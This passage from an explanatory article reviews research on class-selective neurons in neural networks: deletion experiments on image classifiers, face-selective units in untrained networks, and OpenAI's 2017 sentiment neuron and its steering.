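They also examined neurons in two newer networks that an automated method had labelled as bus detectors. The method compares the part of an image where a neuron is active with the part that people have marked as a bus, and an overlap of 4 per cent is enough for the label. In a test on 300 images of buses and 99,700 other images, none of these neurons had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most, and several had none. These results may understate how selective the neurons are, since each photograph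 had only one label. A response to a bus in the background of a picture labelled "traffic light" would count as a false alarm.

The team concluded that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, though they acknowledge that the scope of this conclusion depends on what counts as a detector. They suggest that the butterfly neuron responds to an unidentified feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. Perfect selectivity is possible in principle. Members of the same group had earlier found neurons that separated one letter or word from all others in small networks trained to hold several words in memory at once.

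Nobody ran these measures on Google's network, but the published accuracies limit the possible range of informedness. At the published thresholds, the cat neuron's informedness was between 0.28 and 0.61 and the face neuron's between 0.48 and 0.72, depending on how their errors divide between misses and false alarms. Both ranges lie below the butterfly neuron's 0.82. The comparison is rough because AlexNet was trained with labels, its test left out every photograph it had misclassified, and Google's team chose thresholds for accuracy, not informedness. Still, the 2012 neurons would probably not have met a standard that the butterfly neuron failed.

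Gale and colleagues also tested feature visualization, the technique that had produced Google's blurry cat face. They generated 100 images for each of about 2,300 hidden neurons, with a newer method that makes more realistic pictures, and asked volunteers whether each set had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of the volunteers said yes for only 3 to 4 per cent of the neurons. For those neurons, the object they named usually differed from the class of the photograph that activated the neuron most. For one neuron they said "dogs", and its top photograph was a retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was computer monitors. It was therefore unusual for a hidden neuron to produce a recognisable picture, which counts slightly in favour of the face and cat neurons, but such a picture did not reliably show what else the neuron responded to.

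### Face units in networks that never saw an image

Google's researchers took their face neuron as evidence that a network can learn about faces just from being shown many of them. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) weakened that interpretation in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, where they found face-selective units in untrained copies of AlexNet with random weights.

The researchers showed each network 200 greyscale pictures from each of six categories: faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to each other category, with a difference that chance would produce less than once in a thousand tests. In this study a "unit" is one channel at one position in the image, so the last convolutional layer has 43,264 of them. On average about 250 of these units, or 0.58 per cent, were face-selective.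 Chance alone would have produced about 20 at most, even if a unit had needed to respond more to faces than to only one other category.

The units also responded more to faces than to other images in picture sets that the team had not used to select them, and responded less to scrambled or upside-down faces. Some still responded more to faces when the faces changed size, position or viewing angle. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Cheon, Baek and Paik, 2022) extended this finding to other objects. The kind of robustness that Google's team tested in 2012 is therefore not, by itself, a sign of learning, because some of it can come from a network's layered design.

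Yet before training, the best neuron in Google's network had scored only 67.0 per cent on faces, barely above the 64.8 per cent for always answering "no". The two results are compatible because a unit can have a statistically reliable preference for faces and still be almost useless for deciding whether a particular picture shows one. With 200 pictures per category, a unit can pass the 2021 test if its average response to faces is about a third of a standard deviation higher than to any other category. If its responses follow bell curves, the same unit would classify about 65.0 per cent of the 2012 test images correctly. A gap of 0.6 standard deviations would give about 67.0 per cent, the score of Google's best untrained neuron.

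Baek and colleagues also trained their networks. When they added faces to the training set as a labelled category, the face units became more selective, but their number fell from 4,267 in the untrained networks to 3,585. When they instead removed categories with recognisable faces, the number fell to 2,452 and the remaining units became less selective than before training. Ordinary ImageNet training also weakened selectivity, although the photographs include many faces, because "face" is not one of the labels. What a network learns about faces evidently depends on its task as well as on whether faces appear in its images.

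In Google's earlier control experiment, the best neuron trained without faces scored 72.5 per cent, against 81.7 with faces and 67.0 with random weights. Compared with random weights, training without faces helped in 2012 but hurt in 2021. The tasks may explain the difference. Google's network was trained to rebuild whole images, which favours general visual features, whereas AlexNet was trained to sort photographs into categories that did not include faces. Google's automatic filter may also have missed some faces, while Baek's team removed theirs by inspection.

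Face-like shapes in other objects could have contributed too. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026) describes networks trained to predict the activity of a face-selective area in the human brain. The networks were still face-selective when the researchers excluded all faces from the training data, perhaps because the brain area also responds to circles and other face-like patterns. But they learned from recordings of an area that already responds selectively to faces, so they are only loosely comparable to Google's experiment.

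Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, disputed claims of selectivity in untrained networks. They tested 20 such networks with pictures from the same Stanford collection as Baek's team, but required a much larger difference, equivalent to almost 0.6 standard deviations. None of the networks had units that passed for all three of the categories tested (faces, bodies and scenes). Some units passed a looser test, but their preferences did not hold up consistently on new pictures. All 35 trained networks had selective units. Baek's team found that their face units did generalise, so the studies still disagree about new pictures. Their findings on the strength of the preference are easier to reconcile, because random weights can produce a weak preference for faces, while a strong one generally takes training.

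The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of Google's claim. Finding a face-selective neuron does not show that a network learned from faces, but Google's best detector improved with training, and improved more when the training images included faces. There is no such control for the cat neuron. Animal research gives some support to the Google team's suggestion that babies might learn faces by exposure. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes monkeys whose carers wore masks for a year so that the animals saw no faces. The monkeys did not develop the brain regions that normally respond to faces, though they developed regions for hands, bodies and scenes.

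### The cat neuron and deletion

Neither Le and colleagues nor these later researchers deleted the 2012 cat neuron, so it is unknown whether the network used it for anything.

Dipani and Ratan Murty used the activations of trained networks to predict how face, body and scene areas in people's brains would respond to photographs. Leaving out all the category-selective units had little effect on the predictions, and using only those units made them much worse. The useful information was evidently spread across the rest of the layer. They left the units out only when making the predictions and kept the networks intact, so they did not test whether the networks could still recognise faces without their face units.

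The obvious test for Google's network would have been to set the cat neuron to zero and measure whether the network's ability to rebuild pictures fell more for cats than for other things. Researchers could also have tried this on the classifiers that the team later trained on ImageNet's labels, counting how many more cats they missed with the neuron at zero.

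## What happens when class-selective neurons are deleted from image classifiers

Researchers have deleted thousands of neurons from other image networks to see whether those that respond mainly to one class matter more than the rest. In 2018 a team at DeepMind reported that they do not. Later that year a team from MIT and Harvard reported that deleting one such neuron can make a network much worse at recognising particular scenes. The results are compatible, because DeepMind measured performance over all classes together, while the MIT and Harvard team also measured it class by class.

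### The class selectivity index

Most of this work ranks neurons by the class selectivity index, the index of averages that Gale and colleagues later found could be misleading:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation for all the other classes. In a convolutional network, researchers first average a channel's activation over every position in the image.

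Suppose a network sorts pictures into ten classes, and one neuron's activation averages 6 on cats, 4 on dogs and 1.75 on each of the other eight classes. Its average over the nine classes other than cats is (4 + 8 × 1.75)/9 = 2, so its index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. Any neuron with an index of 0.5 responds three times as strongly to its preferred class as it does, on average, to the other classes.

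A neuron with a low index can still be informative. If six of the ten classes are animals and four are vehicles, a neuron that averages 4 on every animal and 0 on every vehicle separates the two groups perfectly, but its index is only about 0.29.

### DeepMind's deletion experiments

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested three kinds of network: a small one that read handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network that sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They deleted a neuron by holding its activation at zero for every image, then measured how much the network's loss rose on test images. Loss measures error and is high when a network gives the correct answer a low probability.

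In the digit network, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity index and the damage from deleting it was 0.095 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the two were almost unrelated. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, which means that deleting selective neurons tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, deleting highly selective neurons did no more damage than deleting others. The team got similar results with mutual information, which can detect neurons that carry information about several classes, so the index's failure to detect such neurons does not explain the finding.

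Morcos and colleagues concluded that class selectivity is a poor guide to a neuron's importance, and suggested that highly selective neurons might even be harmful. Part of their evidence for harm was that batch normalization, a standard training technique that rescales activations, made their networks less selective and more resistant to neuron deletion. However, batch normalization also changes training in other ways.

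The paper's larger subject was why some networks do well on new images and others only memorise their training images. The team trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and deleted more and more neurons from each. The five networks that did best on new images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst. A good classifier may therefore depend little on any single neuron, selective or not.

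DeepMind's announcement, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018), went further than the paper by saying that "cat neurons" were "no more important than confusing neurons", meaning neurons whose responses are hard to interpret. The experiments ranked neurons by their selectivity for the classes the network was sorting, not by how easy they were to interpret. A neuron that responds to wheels is easy to interpret, but its class selectivity may be modest because cars, buses and bicycles all have wheels. The paper acknowledges that the team had not measured selectivity for features like these, but the announcement omits this. The announcement also mentions sentiment neurons, although the experiments covered only image classifiers.

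### Overall accuracy and accuracy on one class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, deleted neurons from AlexNet and from an 18-layer network. They trained versions of both on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs in 365 scene classes. One neuron in the Places version of AlexNet responded most strongly to beds. Deleting it lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 points on bedrooms. Deleting another neuron, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

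Overall accuracy hides such losses because it averages over all the classes. With 365 classes of equal size, a 23-point loss on one of them lowers the average by only 0.06 points. A neuron's apparent importance can therefore depend entirely on which figure a researcher looks at. Suppose a test has 100 classes with 100 images each. Deleting neuron A makes the network miss 30 more bedrooms and changes nothing else, while deleting neuron B makes it miss one more image in each of 60 classes:

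| Neuron deleted | Loss in overall accuracy | Largest loss on any class |
|---|---|---|
| A (selective) | 0.3 points | 30 points |
| B (unselective) | 0.6 points | 1 point |

Neuron B is twice as important as neuron A if we measure overall accuracy, but neuron A is 30 times as important if we measure accuracy on the worst-affected class. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in their AlexNet. Deleting its more selective neurons reduced overall accuracy less, as DeepMind had reported, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the neurons lowered accuracy on some class by at least 10 points when deleted.

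With 365 classes, the largest change in class accuracy could be sizeable by chance alone. Suppose deleting a neuron changes whether the network is right on 5 per cent of images, for better as often as for worse. With 200 test images per class, as in the Places test, the worst-affected class would typically lose about 5 points by chance. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50 test images for each, it would lose about 10. Chance can't explain the losses on youth hostels and waterfalls, which are much too large, but it might explain a 10-point loss on one ImageNet class. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) illustrates the problem in a newer network. With 50 images per class, extra training alone shifted class accuracies about as much as removing 70 per cent of the weights did on top of it.

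As a control subject to the same luck, Zhou and colleagues also deleted random directions, like those in Szegedy and colleagues' galleries. The largest drops in accuracy on a class were smaller than when they deleted single neurons. The network's accuracy on particular classes therefore depended more on single neurons than on arbitrary combinations of them, a difference that the galleries did not show.

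*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020) explains why deleting a selective neuron can improve overall performance. The researchers picked out 597 fairly selective neurons in one layer of AlexNet whose deletion lowered the total loss. Deleting such a neuron usually made the network worse on the neuron's preferred class and slightly better on the others. Deleting a cat neuron might have this effect if the neuron also fires weakly for foxes, making the network more likely to call them cats. The effects were tiny, and the researchers used only the five images per class that the networks handled best, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

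### Deleting groups of neurons

Deleting one neuron may do little damage because others carry the same information. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, give the example of two neurons with identical activations. The network can lose either one without harm if its later weights are adjusted, however informative that neuron is. In one 500-neuron layer of their networks, they had to delete about 250 neurons to destroy the ability to classify, yet 100 of the layer's neurons were enough for full accuracy.

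A network can also need a neuron to detect a class even if that neuron isn't selective for it. For example, two neurons might each fire on half of all cat pictures and half of all other pictures, but exactly one of them fires when the picture shows a cat, and both or neither fire when it does not. Each neuron alone has a selectivity of zero, but the network needs both to detect cats.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, deleted small groups from VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on Places. For each scene class, they ranked the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer by how much deleting each one hurt accuracy on that class. They ranked the neurons on training images and tested the groups on new ones, which avoids rewarding lucky choices. Deleting the four most important neurons for ski resorts cut the network's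 accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Larger deletions had these effects:

| Neurons deleted | Ski resorts against other scenes (%) | All 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |
| Guessing | 50 | 0.27 |

About 4 per cent of the layer was therefore nearly enough to recognise ski resorts, and without those neurons the network could hardly recognise them. Other classes showed the same pattern. Deleting the 20 most important neurons for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0 per cent on that class, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points.

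The four most important neurons for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. A snow neuron presumably fires for several kinds of scene, which would lower its class selectivity index. Bau and colleagues found that the neurons that best matched a recognisable concept tended to be important to many classes. This fills part of the gap in DeepMind's experiments by showing that a network can depend on easily interpretable neurons that are not especially selective for any one class.

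They also deleted neurons from a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 neurons that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3 per cent and left the buildings in place. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so the network did not rely on those 20 neurons alone to draw trees.

Mixing neurons from different layers can also reverse a result. Suppose two first-layer neurons have selectivity indices of 0.1 and 0.2, and deleting them lowers accuracy by 3 and 4 points. Two second-layer neurons have indices of 0.6 and 0.7, and deleting them lowers accuracy by 0.5 and 1 point. Within each layer the more selective neuron matters more, but across all four neurons the two most selective seem to matter least. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Amjad and colleagues found an instance of it in small networks, using a related measure of selectivity, and argued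 that it explained DeepMind's result.

It can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately and still found that selective neurons didn't tend to matter more. Batch normalization may explain some of the remaining difference. DeepMind's convolutional networks used it, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak link between selectivity and importance in networks with batch normalization.

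### Setting a neuron to zero or to its average

The effect of deleting a neuron also depends on the value that replaces its activation. Suppose a tenth of the images show cats, and a cat neuron has an activation of 10 on those images and 0 on the rest. Setting the activation to 0 affects only the cat images. Setting it to its average of 1 removes most of the cat signal but also adds a small false signal to every other image.

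A neuron whose activation is 5 on every image carries no information about the image, so setting it to its average changes nothing. Setting it to zero, however, changes the next layer's input for every image, which could do a lot of damage. Deleting neurons by setting them to zero, as DeepMind's comparison did, can therefore exaggerate the importance of unselective ones.

Morcos and colleagues deleted channels by setting them to zero because setting them to their averages did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks. Amjad and colleagues found that zeroing did slightly more damage in a few cases. Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods on growing groups of channels, so their comparison does not show whether using averages would have made selective neurons look more important relative to the others.

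### Training networks to be less selective

Deletion shows what happens when a trained network loses a neuron, but not whether the network had to learn selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing what networks were trained to do. They trained image classifiers to minimise:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity index

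When α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces it, and a positive α has the opposite effect. The average covers the convolutional layers but not the output layer, where each neuron has to represent one class.

They trained an 18-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. With α at zero, the average index was 0.35, so a typical neuron responded about twice as strongly to its preferred class as to the rest, and the network classified 51.6 per cent of test images correctly. With α at −1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 per cent. At −3, the index was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with no penalty. Penalties stronger than that reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they could cut the average index in a 20-layer network about twentyfold and lose only about 2 percentage points of accuracy.

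Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. Even the smallest reward tested lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, and with α at 5, accuracy fell to about 25 per cent.

The penalty could have moved selectivity from single neurons into weighted combinations of them, so Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective combinations they could find. These became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved. But the combinations were still more selective than single neurons, and the penalty hardly affected them in the last two convolutional layers. This is expected because a network that classifies accurately must carry information about the classes in some form.

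The experiment shows that a network can classify well without highly class-selective neurons, but ordinary networks may still use the ones they learn. An ordinary network can depend on its bed neuron to recognise bedrooms, even if a network trained differently could recognise them without one. The penalty applied to selectivity for classes, so it may not have removed neurons that respond to features such as snow or wheels.

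Selectivity can make a network more robust to some image changes and less robust to others. In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested the networks on degraded images, such as blurred or noisy ones. Reducing selectivity raised accuracy on these from 13.5 to 17 per cent. But increasing selectivity made the networks harder to fool with small changes designed to cause errors, and reducing it had the opposite effect.

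### Selective neurons early in training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why networks learn class-selective neurons if they can do without them. They tracked selectivity in 50-layer networks over 90 passes through ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass. It then fell over the next few passes in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

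Deleting the most selective neurons in the early and middle layers generally did more damage near the start of training than later, although deleting random neurons did more damage throughout. The researchers then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to those layers, with α = −20. Networks trained with the penalty from the beginning ended up much less accurate than ordinary networks, while those that got it after one to five passes through the training data did almost as well.

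Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons provide a crude shortcut early in training, when the network behaves almost like a linear classifier, and that those in a trained network are mostly remnants of that stage. The timing of the penalty on selectivity clearly matters, but this explanation is less certain because the penalty may have disrupted something else. Other kinds of early interference, such as corrupted labels, can also do lasting damage. Rewarding selectivity early in training did not help either.

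Studies disagree about late layers. In one, deleting selective neurons from the last group of layers did more damage than deleting random ones, even after training. DeepMind found no relationship in late layers between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from deleting it, and Kanda and colleagues found that selective neurons mattered less overall in the fully connected layers near AlexNet's output. The studies used different networks and deletion methods, so it is hard to say which difference explains the disagreement.

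### Deletion experiments in newer vision models

Recent experiments fit both 2018 findings, but most study groups of neurons or larger components, often in transformers. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) presents a way to find connected groups of neurons that represent a concept. Deleting these groups from vision transformers lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for deleting the same number of units at random.

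How many neurons a model can lose before its output degrades depends on where they are. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) tested models that describe images in words. Making one model's descriptions of dogs much worse required silencing 20,000 of the 239,616 neurons (about 8 per cent) in the part that processes the image. Silencing 70 of the 9,216 neurons in the smaller module that passes visual information to the language model had a similar effect.

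Average accuracy can also hide opposite effects on different classes. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026), researchers deleted several attention heads, components that move information between parts of an image, that they suspected of gender bias. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points on doctors and fell by 5.4 on nurses, while the average over the 19 classes they examined stayed about the same. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) still defines critical neurons as those whose deletion lowers overall accuracy most, a definition that could easily exclude a neuron like the one for beds.

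Selectivity is also an unreliable guide to what a neuron does. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) found 36 neurons in an image-reconstruction model that responded selectively to speckle, a grainy noise. When the researchers gave the model a speckled image and restored only those neurons, the reconstruction did not improve.

Model size may also matter. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied neurons that respond in nearly the same way in separately trained models, including vision models with up to 5 billion weights, in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. In larger models, these shared neurons were more selective and more numerous, but made up a smaller share of all neurons. Their number grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would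 have about four times as many shared ones. The team also used the activations of such neurons to pick out computer code for further training, with nearly perfect accuracy. This result shows how selective the neurons can be, but not whether a model depends on them.

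## The sentiment neuron OpenAI reported in 2017

In 2017, networks trained on unlabelled text were still worse at tasks such as judging sentiment than networks trained on labelled examples. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, suspected that the networks trained on unlabelled text were too small and had been trained on the wrong text. One well-known network had been trained on books, mostly novels, which have little in common with product reviews. They therefore trained a large network on Amazon reviews, which they chose because they wanted good representations of sentiment. This choice made it likely that the network would learn about sentiment, but it was surprising that one neuron seemed to hold nearly all of what it learned. In OpenAI's post announcing the result, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the team wrote that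 they were "very surprised" to find an interpretable feature at all.

### Recurrent networks and the cell state

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, uses the word "hello" to explain why the network needs a state. When predicting the next letter, it should predict "l" after the first "l" and "o" after the second. The current letter is the same both times, so the network can tell the two cases apart only by using what its state stores about earlier letters.

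OpenAI used a type of recurrent network called a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Each neuron in an LSTM has a stored value, its cell state. At every step the network computes three "gates" for each neuron, which are numbers between 0 and 1, and updates the neuron as follows:

new cell state = forget gate × old cell state + input gate × proposed value

output = output gate × tanh(new cell state)

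The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The outputs of all the neurons make up the hidden state, which the network uses to predict the next character and compute the next set of gates.

Suppose one neuron tracks whether the text is inside quotation marks. At the opening mark, its forget gate is 0, its input gate is 1 and the proposed value is 1, so the cell state becomes 1. For the characters that follow, the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, so the cell state stays at 1. At the closing mark, both gates are 0 and the cell state returns to 0. The forget gate has to stay very close to 1 between the marks. If it were 0.99, only about 37 per cent of the stored value would remain after 100 characters.

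Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, found neurons like this in LSTMs trained on *War and Peace* and Linux source code. One neuron's cell state started high on each line and fell with every character until the line ended. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or grew more active as the indentation deepened. A quotation neuron tracked a passage of about 230 characters, although training had adjusted the weights using stretches of only 100 characters. The researchers identified these neurons by looking at text coloured by cell state and did not report how often the neurons were wrong. Karpathy estimated in the blog post that about 5 per cent of the neurons had learned something interpretable, and described the network's state as "largely distributed".

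### Training on 82 million reviews

OpenAI's network had a single layer of 4,096 neurons. It was a multiplicative LSTM, a design that Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*, had introduced the year before. An ordinary LSTM applies the same weights to its previous hidden state whatever character comes next. A multiplicative LSTM first computes an intermediate list of numbers, m:

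m = (A × current character) ⊙ (B × previous hidden state)

A and B are tables of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each character therefore rescales the stored information differently, and the network computes its gates and proposed values from the result, m. Krause and colleagues argued that this helps a network recover from surprising characters. In their tests, the design's prediction error one character after a surprise averaged 2.26 bits, compared with 2.48 for an ordinary two-layer LSTM. OpenAI chose the design because it learned faster.

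The training text was 82 million reviews from 1996 to 2014, about 38 billion bytes (in English, a byte is usually one character). After each byte, the network assigned a probability to every possible next byte, and training adjusted the weights to raise the probability of the one that came next. The network received no labels showing whether a review was favourable. One pass through the text took a month on four graphics processors. By the end, the network's error was 1.12 bits per byte, which is equivalent to giving the correct byte a probability of about 46 per cent each time.

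### How a penalty exposed the neuron

To use the network as a sentiment classifier, the researchers set its state to zero, fed it a review and recorded the 4,096 cell states after the last byte. They applied tanh to each one, so a review of any length became a list of 4,096 numbers between −1 and 1. They then left the network unchanged and fitted a linear classifier to these lists, using reviews that people had labelled positive or negative.

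They fitted the classifier's weights w to make this quantity as small as possible:

classification loss + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|)

The second part is an L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. The more common L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights instead. Suppose neuron A carries a sentiment signal at full strength, neuron B carries it at half strength, and the classifier must reach a total signal of 1. It could give A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0, or give A 0.8 and B 0.4, since 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.

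| Weights | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A = 0.8, B = 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The L2 penalty favours splitting the weight between the two neurons, while the L1 penalty favours putting it all on the stronger one. With thousands of neurons, an L1 penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero.

Radford and colleagues had chosen the L1 penalty because it worked better when they had very few labelled examples. This suggested that most of the neurons were irrelevant to the task, since an L1 penalty is known to help when most inputs are irrelevant. The classifier also used "surprisingly few" neurons, as OpenAI put it, and when the team checked which of them contributed most on several datasets, they found one that tracked sentiment. But an L1 penalty is designed to select few inputs, so the small number of neurons was partly a result of the method. In the example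 above, neuron B has a weight of zero even though it carries the same signal as A. The penalty was a good way to find the sentiment neuron, but it could not show that the other neurons had no information about sentiment.

### One neuron compared with all 4,096

The main evidence comes from IMDB, a collection of film reviews. A histogram of the neuron's final value has two peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on that value classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly. Half the test reviews are positive, so guessing would score 50 per cent. A linear classifier that used all 4,096 neurons scored 92.88 per cent.

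This is much stronger evidence than Google had for its cat neuron. When a test has equal numbers of positive and negative examples, informedness is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the sentiment neuron's is about 0.85. The cat neuron's was at most 0.61, though the tasks differ, since the cat neuron had to pick out one kind of object from many others. More importantly, OpenAI compared the neuron with a classifier that used the whole layer, which Google's team had not done.

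Radford and colleagues inferred from the gap of 0.58 points that "almost all information the model retains that is relevant to sentiment analysis" sits in one number. This claim goes further than the comparison supports. The comparison shows that the neuron is almost enough by itself to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, but not that the other 4,095 neurons lack the information. If ten neurons all tracked sentiment and made the same mistakes, any one of them would score as well as all ten together, and the published figures would look the same.

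To rule this out, the researchers would have had to fit a classifier to the other 4,095 neurons. Donnelly and Roegiest later ran a similar test in *Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019). The claim also assumes that a linear classifier can read everything the network retains, but a more complex classifier might have extracted more. The team published the neuron's accuracy only for IMDB, so it is unclear how close it comes to the accuracy of the full set on other kinds of text.

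The team also coloured the text of reviews to show the neuron's value after each character. Words such as "best" and "horrendous" shifted the value sharply, but it could also change without them. In the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral. The paper shows six reviews, which the team picked at random from 100 in which the neuron's response was especially clear, so they show its behaviour at its best. Radford and colleagues describe the neuron as tracking the local sentiment of a review, so its final value may depend too much on how the review ends.

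### What the whole network could and could not classify

The paper's best-known score, 91.8 per cent on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, came from the classifier that could use all 4,096 neurons. The treebank is a set of sentences from film reviews, and the previous record, 90.2 per cent, came from a combination of 30 models. OpenAI's classifier needed only 11 labelled sentences to match an older network and 232 to match the previous record, while those systems had trained on 6,920. A single strong sentiment neuron could help explain this, because a classifier that relies on one neuron has little to learn beyond where to put the threshold.

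The full set of neurons did well on some tests and poorly on others:

| Test | Whole representation (%) | Best rival in the paper (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from Amazon reviews | 91.4 | 86.3 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 86.9 | 83.1 |
| Stanford treebank, positive or negative | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| Stanford treebank, five grades of sentiment | 52.9 | 53.6 |
| Whole film reviews (IMDB) | 92.9 | 94.1 |
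| Whole business reviews (Yelp) | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Positive or negative phrases from the news | 88.5 | 93.3 |

The network beat its rivals only at telling positive from negative sentences in reviews. The Amazon sentences almost certainly overlapped with the training text, as Radford and colleagues acknowledge. Its failure on the news phrases is the most informative, because that test also involves judging whether an opinion is positive or negative. The network had evidently learned how people praise and criticise things in reviews, which carried over only partly to other writing. It did worse still at judging whether two descriptions of pictures had similar meanings, where its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings, against 0.87 for the best rival.

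On Yelp, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and using about 10,000 times as many added little more than one percentage point. Radford and colleagues offer several explanations. Yelp reviews discuss hospitality, location and atmosphere, which product reviews rarely mention. A network that reads byte by byte may also give too much weight to the last few sentences of a long review. Finally, a linear classifier on a fixed network has limited capacity to learn from extra labels.

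By the time OpenAI announced its first GPT model in 2018, others had raised the treebank record to 93.2 per cent. GPT scored 91.3 per cent. OpenAI wrote that GPT's approach, training on unlabelled text and then adjusting the model with labels, had followed from the sentiment neuron work.

The network trained only on predicting text. The researchers classified reviews as positive or negative afterwards, using human labels, much as Google's team had used labelled cat pictures to find a cat neuron. Futurism's *The Sentiment Neuron* wrongly reported that the network "was able to train itself to analyze sentiment" by classifying the reviews.

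### Steering the neuron

A network that predicts the next byte can also generate text by sampling a byte from its predicted probabilities, taking that byte as its next input, and repeating. Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment neuron's value at 1 or −1 at every step while the network generated reviews, and published five random samples for each value.

With the neuron set to 1, the samples include "Best hammock ever!" and a recommendation for a pair of trousers. With it set to −1, one sample ends "A waste of time and money" and another "Very disappointed". But three of the five negative samples open with praise, such as "Great little item" in a review that goes on to describe the product as hard to attach to a crib. Radford and colleagues note that all their negative samples contain negative sentences, but some also contain positive ones. They suggest that this reflects the training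 text, which has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

That imbalance also makes the positive samples weak evidence, because the network would probably have written mostly favourable reviews without steering. The negative samples are stronger evidence, but the paper includes no success rate, unsteered samples or comparison with steering a different neuron. The team could have generated 1,000 reviews at each setting and asked readers who didn't know the settings to label them.

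Steering also set a slightly different quantity from the one the classifier used. The classifier used tanh of the cell state, while the researchers fixed the neuron's output, which is that tanh value multiplied by the output gate. In normal use, this output can approach 1 or −1 but never reach either, and it would rarely stay near one of them for a whole review. OpenAI called the neuron a "direct dial" for sentiment, but the published samples come only from the two extremes, so they do not show whether a setting of 0.3 would produce a mildly favourable review.

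The negative samples still suggest that the network uses this neuron when it generates text, which the accuracy figures cannot show. They do not suggest that the network would fail without it.

### Why sentiment might end up in one neuron

Radford and colleagues call this an open question and offer two guesses. One is that sentiment is very useful for predicting the text of a review. After "I would", for instance, a happy customer is more likely to write "recommend" and an unhappy one "return". Sentiment also tends to stay the same from one sentence to the next, so one stored value can improve predictions over many sentences. This guess explains why the network would learn sentiment, but not why it would store it in one neuron.

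Their other guess is relevant here because an LSTM's gates act on each neuron separately, which may make it easier to keep a lasting quantity in one place. A quantity stored in one neuron depends on only one forget gate. If the network instead stored sentiment as the sum of two cell states, each at 0.5, both forget gates would have to stay near 1 to preserve the total. If one gate dropped to 0 because the network was using that neuron for something else, half the stored sentiment would disappear.

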